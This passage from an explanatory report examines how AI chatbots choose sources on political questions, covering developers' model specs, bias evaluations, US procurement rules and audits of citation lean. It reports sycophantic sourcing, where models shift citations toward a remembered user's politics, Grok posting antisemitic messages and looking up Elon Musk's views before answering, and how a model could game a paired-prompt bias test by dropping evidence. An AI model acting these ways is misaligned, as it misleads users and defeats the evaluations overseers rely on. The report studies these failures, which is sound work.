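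The October 29 version is a larger reorganization. OpenAI explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions and values to exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. It arranged the rules around five values, including honesty and human agency. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report, compares the main headings and shows that "Seek the truth together", which had contained the rules on objectivity, is no longer among them.

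OpenAI kept the default. Users and developers can still ask for a particular perspective, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), but the model should not infer that preference from guesses about what they want to hear. This amounts to a rule against sycophantic sourcing. The older version already implied it, since only an explicit instruction could override a user-level default, but OpenAI has now stated it clearly.

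OpenAI also added a section on using memories and other context, which will give the model more opportunities to break the rule. According to 日本時事新聞, the model should carry over preferences from earlier chats and keep what a user said separate from what it inferred. If its memory includes both that a tenant lives in Berlin and that the tenant once praised a socialist politician, the model should use the first fact to find the right rent law, but the second shouldn't affect which studies of rent control it cites.

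In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the old and new versions line by line and finds them similar in philosophy and practice. His main complaint is that in many of the new examples, several reasons support the same answer, so the examples don't teach a model how to handle difficult cases. The same is true of the older example about tall people. A more useful example would be a question on which most of the evidence contradicts what most of the public believes.

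### Claude's constitution

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a constitution for them in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue, but on politics the two companies want similar things. Anthropic wants people across the political spectrum to rightly see Claude as fair. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested political questions, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and keep its own opinions on divisive issues to itself, as most professionals who deal with the public do. It should make the best case for most viewpoints if asked. Businesses that build on Claude can change these defaults within limits, for example to run a debating app that argues one side.

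Anthropic did not give a formula for dividing space among views. This avoids the conflict between OpenAI's two weights, but it also means an auditor can read "balanced" as either an even split or due weight.

The constitution says Claude should hold beliefs with as much confidence as the evidence and sound reasoning justify, even where that conflicts with an official scientific or government body. This matters when an agency changes its advice for bad reasons. A chatbot that always deferred to the CDC would have started telling users in 2025 that a link between vaccines and autism could not be ruled out. The drawback is that Claude's judgment of the evidence replaces the agency's, and readers can't easily check that judgment unless Claude also cites the studies behind it.

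Anthropic gives another reason for balance in its passages on epistemic autonomy, which is people's ability to reason their way to their own conclusions. Claude talks to so many people that nudging them all towards one view could affect society more than a single columnist could. Anthropic accepts that people may rely on Claude as they rely on an encyclopedia, provided that Claude is reliable and that they would trust it less if it stopped being reliable. Citations help readers notice if Claude becomes unreliable, but only if they open the links.

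### Grok, Gemini and Llama

xAI's rules deal with searching more directly. The company began publishing the standing instructions for its chatbot Grok in May 2025, after an unauthorized change had made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. In July 2025 it added an instruction for questions about current events, subjective claims or statistics. Grok was to search for "diverse sources representing all parties" and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, without needing to repeat this to the user.

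The instruction to search for sources representing all parties requires coverage but sets no proportions or minimum reliability. The assumption that media opinion is biased is harder to defend. Opinion columns, politicians' posts and lobbyists' reports all have a slant, but the instruction singled out the press. Readers who aren't told about the assumption also can't allow for it.

Another line from the same month told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. xAI deleted it from the instructions for Grok's replies on X within days, after Grok had posted antisemitic messages there. Users then noticed that the newly released Grok 4 sometimes looked up Elon Musk's posts before answering questions on topics such as the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. The written rules had asked for sources from all parties, but xAI had apparently not foreseen that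 Musk's account would be among the first places the model looked. xAI explained that the model, when asked for its opinion, had searched for what the company or its owner thought. It added an instruction to base answers on independent analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

Google's overview of its Gemini app uses something like the epistemic criterion. When primary sources or expert consensus can't settle a matter, Gemini should present a range of views unless the user asks for a single view. In 2024 Google had Gemini decline many questions about elections and refer people to Google Search, which moved the choice of sources from the chatbot to the search engine.

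When Meta announced its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it said that leading language models had historically leaned left on debated topics, and it blamed this on the text available online. Meta wanted Llama to be able to explain both sides of a contentious issue. That goal best fits an even split between two sides, which works poorly for issues with more than two.

### What the developers' tests measure

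OpenAI and Anthropic have both tested their models for political bias. For OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the company wrote about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics. The five ranged from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral wording to charged conservative wording. Another model, GPT-5 thinking, graded the answers from 0 to 1, where 0 is best, on five faults:

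- dismissing the user's political viewpoint
- echoing and amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side selectively where several legitimate views exist
- refusing a political question without a valid reason

The two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower on bias than their predecessors, whose worst scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. Charged prompts produced moderate bias, and charged liberal prompts reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did.

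OpenAI left web search out of the test because separate systems handle retrieval and source selection. This is reasonable for a first test of writing style, but the scores don't measure whether ChatGPT's citations are neutral. A model could score close to zero for bias and still link only to pages from one side whenever it searches.

Selective coverage is the fault closest to source selection, and graders must decide which viewpoints are legitimate before they can grade it. The prompts on a topic also pose different questions. One prompt about the Mexican border is about the costs of leaving it open, and another is about why conservatives oppose immigration, so the answers may properly differ, as with the two minimum-wage queries.

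OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. It attributes the low figure partly to the fact that most conversations with ChatGPT are not about politics. If one response in a hundred were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones.

Anthropic's test, published in November 2025, comes closer to comparing evidence. It has 1,350 pairs of prompts covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task. Each pair asks for the same kind of help from opposite sides, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it. A grader compares the two answers on depth, strength of evidence and other features. The score is the share of pairs rated even-handed. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

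This design detects a model that writes three careful paragraphs for one party and a few weak bullet points for the other. But its standard is equal quality, even when the evidence is unequal. On measure M, an honest essay arguing that jobs disappear could cite one good study, while the opposing essay could cite nine. A grader that compares strength of evidence might mark that pair as biased, and a model could raise its score by leaving out eight of the nine studies or overstating the one.

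Both tests used a model as the grader, and each grader also scored its own answers. OpenAI used GPT-5 Thinking, and Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5. A grader that shares the political blind spots of the model it grades will miss them. OpenAI checked its grader against reference answers written to illustrate the Model Spec, and even those didn't score zero. OpenAI uses a similar method to test whether models follow the Model Spec as a whole. GPT-5 Thinking gives each response five scores from 1 to 7, and the response passes or fails based on the median. Taking the median reduces random variation but doesn't remove a bias that all five scores share.

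Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the company had a rival's model, GPT-5, regrade a sample of 250 prompts, and that GPT-5 and the Claude grader differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but never did what the user had asked. Llama's 66% therefore depends partly on the choice of grader. The Claude grader ranked Gemini and Grok above both Claude models, which is some evidence against simple favoritism.

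Both tests focus on the United States. OpenAI wrote its prompts in American English and took many topics from the main American parties' platforms, though it reports early signs that the same kinds of bias appear in other regions. Anthropic lists the American focus as a limitation, and also notes that it tested single questions instead of long conversations and that political bias has no agreed definition. The scores are also weak evidence about the chatbots people use now, because the tested models are older. OpenAI, for example, retired GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026.

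The lack of a definition is probably the hardest of these problems to fix. Stray (2025) argues in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* that "objectivity" isn't coherent enough to be useful. A company can write 500 more prompts, or translate them into Hindi, without deciding whether a fair answer should reflect public opinion, the evidence or an even split between sides. The question also matters commercially because a US executive order of July 2025 made political neutrality a condition of selling language models to the federal government. Three months later, Axios noted in *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) that it still wasn't clear how companies could comply.

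## What do governments require when they ask for unbiased AI?

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on July 23, 2025. The order covers only the large language models that federal agencies buy. Trump wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace" but must not buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideological agendas.

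Agencies may buy only models developed according to two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate its answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into answers unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

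DEI is the only example of an ideological dogma that Trump's order gives. The order defines DEI in AI to include suppressing facts about race or sex, which violates every standard of fair sourcing. But the definition also covers incorporating concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Whether unconscious bias affects hiring is partly an empirical question, and researchers disagree about it. A chatbot that left out all the studies that found an effect would avoid DEI under this definition but fail at truth-seeking.

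The order's exception for judgments that the user prompts lets a debater ask for one side's sources. It's less clear whether merely mentioning voting Republican counts as a prompt. If it does, the order permits sycophantic sourcing.

The other exception covers judgments that users can readily find out about, so vendors can comply by disclosing them. Trump told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, to let vendors do this by releasing a model's standing instructions, specifications, evaluations or similar documents. A vendor could apparently have its chatbot favor libertarian think tanks if users could easily learn that it did, although the ban on manipulating answers might still apply. Disclosure counts only towards the neutrality principle, so it doesn't excuse false answers.

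If a reward model learned from raters to prefer certain outlets, published instructions won't reveal that either. The order may not prohibit the preference, since nobody encoded it intentionally.

Agencies must put the principles into their contracts. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke it and didn't fix the problem within a reasonable period, the vendor must pay the cost of taking the system out of service.

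### Where the two principles conflict

The truth-seeking principle implies accuracy-weighting, which means citing one source that says the invented measure M reduces employment and nine that say it doesn't. The neutrality principle doesn't imply any particular list of sources. An even split, due weight and equal approval could all count as nonpartisan if a developer applied them the same way to both parties.

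The principles conflict if an agency judges neutrality by results. Suppose it tests a chatbot on 100 factual questions that divide the parties. The evidence favors the answer Democrats prefer on 60 of them and the answer Republicans prefer on 40. A chatbot that always follows the evidence has a lean of

(40 − 60) / 100 = −0.2.

The chatbot would have to side against the evidence on ten questions to reach zero. The agency could also reach zero by choosing different questions, without changing the chatbot.

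A reliability floor raises the same problem. A developer might exclude low-rated outlets, knowing that this will remove more right-leaning ones. This looks like good practice under the truth-seeking principle, but a hostile official could call it an intentional partisan judgment. The Federal Trade Commission's settlements with advertising agencies, which count judgments about the accuracy of news as political viewpoints, would make that reading more likely.

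The order doesn't rank the principles. The sensible way to reconcile them is to apply truth-seeking to facts and neutrality to values. The wording partly supports this, because the truth-seeking principle covers prompts "seeking factual information or analysis". But "analysis" could include the question of whether the government should adopt M, which depends on both facts and values.

### What the budget office added

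OMB's director, Russell Vought, issued memorandum M-26-04 on December 11, 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline. The memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), repeats the neutrality principle but omits the phrase "such as DEI". The order still contains the phrase, so the omission may have little legal effect.

Vought turned the principles mainly into requests for documents. Agencies must ask every vendor for four things:

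- a policy on acceptable uses
- a summary of the model, the system or its data, such as a model card
- guides for users
- a way to report answers that violate the principles, which can be a general inbox

Most large developers already publish the first three, and none of the four has to explain how a model chooses sources.

An agency that wants more assurance can ask for "enhanced" disclosure. Vought's list includes a model's instructions for when reliable information is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation, and the methods and results of bias evaluations, such as tests that use pairs of prompts on political topics. Agencies may want more documentation for chatbots that serve the public. They may need less documentation of neutrality for a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents, where Vought expected truth-seeking to matter more.

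Citations appear once, in the enhanced list, which mentions product features that require a model to cite its sources or otherwise show where its output came from. These features would let an agency audit the model's choice of sources, but Vought didn't explain what would make that choice fair.

He also set no passing score. Vendors can submit results from evaluations like OpenAI's and Anthropic's, but one agency could accept a result that another rejected. OpenAI's evaluation left out web search, so an agency that wanted to know about citations might have to ask for a different test or run its own.

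Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give their staff a way to report violations. They should also add the requirements to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before using an option to extend one. The memo doesn't bind national security systems, though Vought encouraged agencies to apply it to them. It expires two years after it was issued unless OMB decides otherwise.

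### From memo to contract

The Energy Department sent its contracting officers a ready-made clause on May 8, 2026. The department's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) defines a neutral system as one that "will not systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. This definition doesn't depend on anyone's intentions, so it covers a slant the system learned from raters. But "viewpoint" also covers views that the evidence contradicts. Read literally, the clause would bar a chatbot from consistently citing the scientific consensus on what causes global warming, even though the clause also requires factual and accurate output.

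The department's clause addresses sycophancy more clearly than the order does. It requires the system to stay neutral unless the user makes an "explicit request for a particular perspective", and a user's remark about voting Republican wouldn't qualify.

Contractors must test for bias, including with paired prompts where feasible, and check every year that they still comply. The clause describes the test suites as contractor-provided, government-approved and government-defined, so it isn't clear who writes them. A contractor that fails gets a written notice and time to fix the problem. If the problem isn't fixed, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system or record the failure in the contractor's performance history. The department has left out its management and operating contracts for now, because applying the policy to research is complicated. Outside organizations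 run most of the national laboratories under these contracts.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, went through two drafts before it issued a clause. The first, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was published in March. It named DEI again and left out the exception for judgments prompted by the user. Its sourcing requirement was the most useful in any of these documents. A system that searched for documents would have to provide "complete source attribution including direct links and relevant excerpts". An official could then check each claim against the passage behind it instead of searching a 90-page report for that passage.

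GSA revised the draft in June, and the unbiased AI provisions were the only part that became stricter, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). GSA dropped the reference to DEI but required contractors to "ensure" compliance, where the March draft had asked only for commercial efforts. It also listed ways ideological content might enter a system, including the choice of training data, the standing instructions and the documents the system retrieves. A slanted choice of sources could therefore have put a contractor in breach even if every sentence in the answer was accurate.

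A coalition of federal contractors objected that firms that only resell or integrate someone else's model cannot "guarantee model neutrality" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The software company Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, asked for a standard of "commercially reasonable efforts", according to 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of American news reports.

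The contractors got much of what they wanted. The clause that GSA issued in the fall requires only "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, according to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). It drops the ban on building in partisan or ideological judgments and caps a contractor's decommissioning costs at 25% of the affected order. But GSA kept the right to run automated tests for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", and it can suspend a model at any time.

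The wording changed a good deal in 15 months:

| Document | Vendor's duty | Neutrality wording |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | Develop models in accordance with both principles | No manipulation in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" |
| OMB memo, December 2025 | Supply documents and accept contract terms on both principles | The same, without DEI |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | Make "commercial efforts" to ensure compliance | DEI named again, with no exception for user requests |
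| Energy Department clause, May 2026 | Comply as a condition of payment | No systematic favor for any party, ideology or viewpoint by default |
| GSA draft, June 2026 | "Ensure" compliance | No manipulation in favor of "ideological dogma" |
| GSA clause, October 2026 | Make "reasonable efforts" on accuracy and objectivity | Mostly removed, but GSA may test for "unsolicited ideological content" |

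The clause took effect on October 19, and GSA planned to add it to its main catalogue of contracts on November 6, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its existing regulations, so formal rulemaking still has to follow, and the wording could change again.

One day after the clause took effect, the Pentagon issued guidance that keeps the language GSA had mostly removed. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that, under the memo, compliance with the White House directives is mandatory. The memo also includes templates for enforcing the Unbiased AI Principles, and military buyers can adapt them to each purchase. The same chatbot may therefore have to meet a neutrality requirement for the Army but only an accuracy requirement for a civilian agency that buys through GSA.

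Two related disputes went to court in 2026, though neither was about whether a chatbot's answers were neutral. Trump had called Anthropic a "radical left, woke" company and ordered agencies to stop using its technology after it refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models. Anthropic sued over the blacklisting, and Trump later said he no longer saw the company as a security threat, 商傳媒 reports. In June, a group of states challenged the administration's anti-DEI requirements for federal contractors. Their attorneys general argue that contractors must guess which activities the government may penalize (Miller, 2026, *Lawsuit targets Trump administration’s anti-DEI federal contract policies*). Vendors could make a similar complaint about the term "ideological dogma".

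Someone who thinks an agency's chatbot is slanted can't sue under the order, because it creates no legal rights against the government. A vendor that loses a contract could still dispute the termination or argue that it was unconstitutional.

### A legitimate buyer's demand?

Supporters argue that the government chooses what it buys, and that officials who use a chatbot to research a policy shouldn't get one party's case without knowing it. Trump's examples of bias include a model that drew the Founding Fathers with the wrong race or sex, and another that refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races. People can object to either without sharing Trump's view of DEI, because the first model got history wrong and the second treated similar requests differently.

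The evidence of slant goes beyond these anecdotes. In the large American survey from 2025, even many Democrats saw the models as left-leaning. 商傳媒 cites a more recent *Washington Post* analysis of about 29 sensitive issues, in which Claude Opus 4.8 gave left-leaning arguments 43% of the time and both sides 47% of the time, and never gave only the right's arguments. Those figures are a good reason to investigate, though the evidence may support the left's answer on some questions.

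Critics mostly accept that agencies should test for bias but object to the vague terms. In August 2026 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and three other civil society groups asked GSA to delete the principles because it hadn't explained how developers should implement or measure "historical accuracy" or "objectivity" (EPIC, 2026). They also called the requirement technically infeasible. They are right if it means that no answer may ever be slanted, since models' answers vary. A limit on average slant over a fixed set of questions would be feasible, but GSA would first have to choose a standard to measure slant against.

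Vague terms give officials more power. The order's "such as" leaves room for each president to add to its list of dogmas. The four groups warned that developers might change their models to suit a particular administration's politics. This would resemble sycophantic sourcing, with the government in place of the rater. A vendor that expects officials to dislike citations of a certain newspaper can stop citing it without being told to, and can change its sources again if the next administration dislikes a different newspaper.

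Secret tests would make this worse. Under the June draft, GSA had to reveal its benchmarks only if it cited bias as the reason for acting against a contractor. GSA could publish the standard and a few sample questions, and keep the rest private so that vendors couldn't train their models to pass. Vendors would then know whether officials wanted sources split evenly or weighted by evidence.

GSA's final wording eased some of these worries. In Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, one of the four groups, says the clause leaves less room for "political weaponization", though an official could still try to coerce a vendor. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, another of the groups, doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means, and most vendors wouldn't either. An answer about measure M that cites nine studies finding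 no job losses might look ideological to an official who is sure that M destroys jobs.

### Free speech

The constitutional argument is partly about whether the government is buying a service or controlling speech. No company has a right to sell the government a chatbot that campaigns for one party. But in a 2013 case about HIV funding, the Supreme Court ruled that the government can't use its money to control what recipients say outside the program it pays for.

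The order could have that effect because it covers how companies develop their models. A company that sells everyone the same model might have to change its answers to private users in order to keep its federal customers. A separate version for the government, with its own instructions, would largely avoid the problem. Vought's memo allows for this, since it lists customizable system instructions among the features agencies can ask about.

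The Court also ruled in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that a state may not interfere with private speech to impose its own idea of ideological balance. That case was about social media companies deciding which posts to show, which is similar to choosing which sources to cite. But a platform's staff write rules about posts, while a model may favor certain sources for reasons nobody at the company chose, so a court might hesitate to call its answers the developer's speech. The ruling would also help a developer less against a government's requirements for chatbots it buys than against a law covering all chatbots.

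### Missouri and China

State attorneys general can investigate chatbots that governments don't buy. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, demanded records from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. He complained that chatbots had ranked Trump last among the five most recent presidents on antisemitism, and suggested that such answers might deceive consumers. He pointed to facts in Trump's favor, such as moving the US embassy in Israel to Jerusalem. A fair answer might well include the embassy move, but it could still rank Trump last, because a ranking depends on how much each fact should count.

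Bailey's demand raises a more serious free speech problem than the federal order does. A state that can punish companies for an unflattering ranking is regulating what they tell the public, and it has no contract with them to justify this.

China's rules openly favor one ideology. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Companies must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites people to subvert state power. They must also take steps to make their output more accurate, but a chatbot can't both describe the Tiananmen Square massacre accurately and satisfy the censors.

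Unlike OMB and GSA, China also sets numerical thresholds. Under a technical standard from 2024, developers shouldn't train on a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful, and a model should refuse at least 95% of the test questions it is supposed to refuse. These thresholds make compliance with the state's standard easier to check, but they don't measure neutrality.

American agencies can ask whether China's rules have shaped a model they want to buy. Vought's enhanced list includes any changes a developer made to comply with the regulations of any government other than the US federal government, whether foreign or a US state such as Missouri.

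## What do AI systems cite, and does it change with the user?

Governments and developers promise neutral answers, but there is little evidence about which sources AI systems cite. Several audits have counted citations, but each compares them with a different standard, often an unstated one. Very few studies have tested whether the sources change with the user's politics. Most research on political sycophancy measures the opinions in an answer rather than the sources it cites.

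### News citations in Search Arena

Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analyzed the 366,087 citations in the Search Arena conversations that Miroyan and colleagues collected between March and May 2025. The citations came from 12 models made by OpenAI, Google and the AI search company Perplexity, and only 9% of them led to news outlets.

Yang based each outlet's political leaning on the links shared by 1.5 million American Twitter users whose accounts other researchers had matched to voter registration records. Scores run from −1, for outlets shared mostly by Democrats, to +1, for outlets shared mostly by Republicans. Yang counted outlets below −0.33 as left-leaning, those above 0.33 as right-leaning and the rest as center. For quality scores, Yang used the combined ratings that Lin and colleagues built.

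| Provider | Left-leaning share of news citations | Right-leaning share | High-quality share | Share going to the 20 most-cited outlets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14.5% | 0.3% | 96.2% | 67.3% |
| Google | 26.3% | 0.8% | 92.2% | 31.9% |
| Perplexity | 23.6% | 1.2% | 89.7% | 28.5% |

Most citations went to center outlets, and OpenAI's models gave 22.8% of theirs to Reuters. But the models cited left-leaning outlets 20 to 48 times as often as right-leaning ones. Yang calls this a pronounced liberal bias, assuming that an even split between left and right would be fair.

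Under accuracy-weighting, the same figures might show less slant or none. To check this, an auditor would have to predict each outlet's share from its reliability and its coverage of the topic, as The Economist did for Google. Yang didn't do this. A difference in reliability could explain part of the imbalance, but it is unlikely to explain a ratio of 48 to one unless very few reliable outlets count as right-leaning on this scale.

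The scale is a problem for outlets outside the United States because their scores reflect which Americans share their articles, not where the outlets stand in their own countries' politics. Three such outlets, El País, Le Monde and the Russian business site RBC, account for about a quarter of the left-leaning citations by OpenAI's models. Most of the questions weren't political, so the figures describe news citations in general and aren't direct evidence about answers on abortion or taxes.

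### Audits that use other standards

*How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* (2025) gave models a list of ten outlets to cite and tested whether each outlet got an equal share. ChatGPT and Claude mostly cited the *Washington Post*, the *New York Times* and CNN, and rarely cited Fox News or the *New York Post*. The study counts the *New York Times* and CNN as left-leaning, while Yang puts both in the center. If Yang had counted them as left-leaning, Perplexity's left-leaning share would have risen by 3.3 points. The models also often cited sources outside the list. Gemini did so for 99.4% of its citations, so the test provides almost no evidence about Gemini's leaning.

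An audit in Iceland found that AI references tilted to the right. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) matched 153 references to nine Icelandic news outlets and used a national survey to identify the politics of each outlet's audience. Outlets with right-leaning audiences got 57% of the references. The study measures tilt against public opinion, comparing those audiences with the population as a whole. The researchers call the result exploratory, and an outlet's audience may not share the slant of a particular article. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that AI systems lean left everywhere.

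For *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) sent neutral questions to search engines and chatbots before the 2024 European Parliament and US presidential elections. They compared how often the answers mentioned each political group against four standards: equal shares, past election results, polls and media coverage. Search engines in Europe mentioned the far right more than any of these would predict. The chatbots were more balanced, though there was some evidence that they overrepresented the far right and the Greens.

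Those results are about mentions, which aren't citations. An article that attacks a far-right party still mentions it, and the version of ChatGPT in the study couldn't search the web. The chatbot sample was also small, at 205 answers. But reporting how one set of answers compares with several standards is a good model for citation audits, because readers can see whether a finding depends on the choice of standard.

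Other audits use ordinary search results as the standard. Yang describes one by Jaidka and Furniturewala that covered more than 80,000 queries in 11 countries. It found that an AI search tool leaned slightly less to the left than Google News but returned more low-quality material. This standard doesn't measure any slant that a chatbot shares with Google's results.

Ratings also cover only part of what AI systems cite. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) compares ordinary Google results with the sources in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above them. Its ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check covered 20.8% of the ordinary results and 18.7% of the AI Overview sources. The unrated sources could lean either way. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of four AI search engines, couldn't retrieve the content of 16.2% of the cited sources, apparently because they were videos, images or other formats.

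An audit of one product also can't show which sources another uses. A review of recent audits in *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) reports low overlap between the sources of Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini, even though Google makes all three.

### The name or the article?

An audit of a live system can't show why a model prefers an outlet, because different outlets publish different articles. Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, avoided this problem by giving models two articles about the same event, one from a left-leaning outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet. The model had to answer a question and cite exactly one of the articles. They tested 1,340 pairs from 2024, each in both orders, then repeated the test with the outlets' names hidden and again with the names swapped.

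The table converts their results to the lean scale from −1 (all left) to +1 (all right). The "swapped" column still counts each article by its original side. If the effects of the name and the article simply add together, swapping the names reverses only the name's effect. Half the difference between "shown" and "swapped" is then the part of the lean due to the name, and their average is the part due to the article.

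| Model | Names shown | Names hidden | Names swapped | Part due to the name | Part due to the article |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.092 | −0.051 | −0.027 | −0.032 | −0.059 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.068 | −0.021 | +0.007 | −0.038 | −0.030 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.067 | −0.014 | +0.047 | −0.057 | −0.010 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.050 | −0.012 | +0.028 | −0.039 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | −0.106 | −0.041 | +0.033 | −0.070 | −0.037 |

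Dai and colleagues conclude that the outlet matters more than the content, which is true for four of the five models. For GPT-4o, the content accounts for nearly two-thirds of the lean. The overall effect is also modest. GPT-4o's lean of −0.092 means that it cited the left-leaning article about 55% of the time.

The standard is again an even split, which is easier to defend here because human checkers judged the two articles equally relevant in 94% of 50 sampled pairs. They didn't check which article was more accurate. In one example, CNN Business and Fox Business both report that the US economy added 216,000 jobs in December, and either would be a fine source for that figure.

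Models evidently recognize an outlet's politics far better than an article's. GPT-4o classified articles correctly 63.6% of the time from the text alone and 99.8% of the time from the outlet's name alone. Six ordinary retrieval programs, tested on the same pairs, had leans between −0.02 and +0.03. Much of the preference therefore seems to enter when the language model chooses among documents rather than when the retrieval program finds them.

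Khan and colleagues looked for a simple explanation of the models' preferences by counting how often each outlet's name appeared with the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten large collections of training text. The counts didn't explain the preferences. Fox News had high counts but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC had low counts and ranked high.

Telling a model to be fair may increase its lean to the left. Dai and colleagues tried two such instructions, one of which asked the model to analyze each document's possible bias first, and the lean grew in nearly all cases. Hiding source names reduces the lean, but a model without that information may also cite a hoax.

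### When the wording changes

Dai and colleagues also tested slanted questions by having GPT-4o write one question from only the left-leaning article and another from only the right-leaning one. When GPT-4o answered them, its lean was −0.24 for the left-slanted question and +0.07 for the right-slanted one, a gap of 0.31. Across the five models, the gap ranged from 0.31 to 0.50, many times larger than the 0.023 to 0.045 that Tang and colleagues found for retrievers.

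This probably isn't strong evidence of sycophantic sourcing, because a question written from one article is easier to answer from that article. GPT-4o's gap was still 0.31 when the researchers hid the outlets' names, so the model wasn't choosing congenial outlets by name. It may have cited the article that fit the question better.

### When the system remembers the user

Chatbots increasingly store facts about their users and use those facts in later conversations. According to CJR's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026), researchers studied 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users and found that the system had created 96% of the entries without an explicit instruction from the user. The article, published in April, noted that no study had directly tested how personalization affects chatbots' news sources.

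The studies available then measured the opinions chatbots expressed, not the sources they cited. CJR describes an experiment with 38 people at MIT and Penn State in which chatbots reflected users' political beliefs back to them. Törnberg and Schimmel also measured opinions. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) usefully separates the effect of the user's identity from that of the user's stated opinion, but it too measures changes in the model's stance. These studies don't settle what happens to sources, because a chatbot could soften its tone for a Republican without changing its links, or the reverse.

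The closest direct test came six months later. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) asked six recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, such as whether fraud was likely to play a role. Each question had a fixed pool of ten search results, with three articles each from left-leaning, center and right-leaning publishers, plus one article that promoted a false claim or conspiracy theory. Only a short memory about the user varied between conditions. Ten repetitions of every combination gave 3,000 trials.

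Hagar measured the lean of the first three sources in each answer. The table shows how each memory changed that lean, averaged over the six models.

| What the system remembered | Change in lean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The user identifies as a Republican | +0.125 | 0.081 to 0.166 |
| The user identifies as a Democrat | −0.035 | −0.072 to 0.002 |
| The user distrusts mainstream media and has a theory about election integrity | +0.123 | 0.085 to 0.161 |
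| The user is a college professor | −0.04 | −0.074 to −0.001 |
| The user is a real estate broker | −0.03 | −0.07 to 0.01 |
| The user keeps a houseplant | +0.013 | −0.025 to 0.051 |

The Republican memory had about the same effect as replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in every five answers. The difference between the Republican and the Democrat was 0.16, while the difference for the invented Model X was 0.8. The sourcing was therefore sycophantic, but only mildly. Professors tend to be Democrats and real estate brokers tend to be Republicans, but neither job had a statistically significant effect, so there is no good evidence that the models inferred a user's politics from an occupation.

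Hagar suggests that the Republican memory mattered more because the models already leaned left without any memory, so they had less room to move further left. But their leans without a memory ran only from −0.10 to −0.36, and three left-leaning sources in a row would have scored −1, so they still had room to move. The models may instead have already treated an anonymous user much like a Democrat, which would fit Törnberg and Schimmel's finding that models tend to assume an anonymous questioner expects a left-leaning answer.

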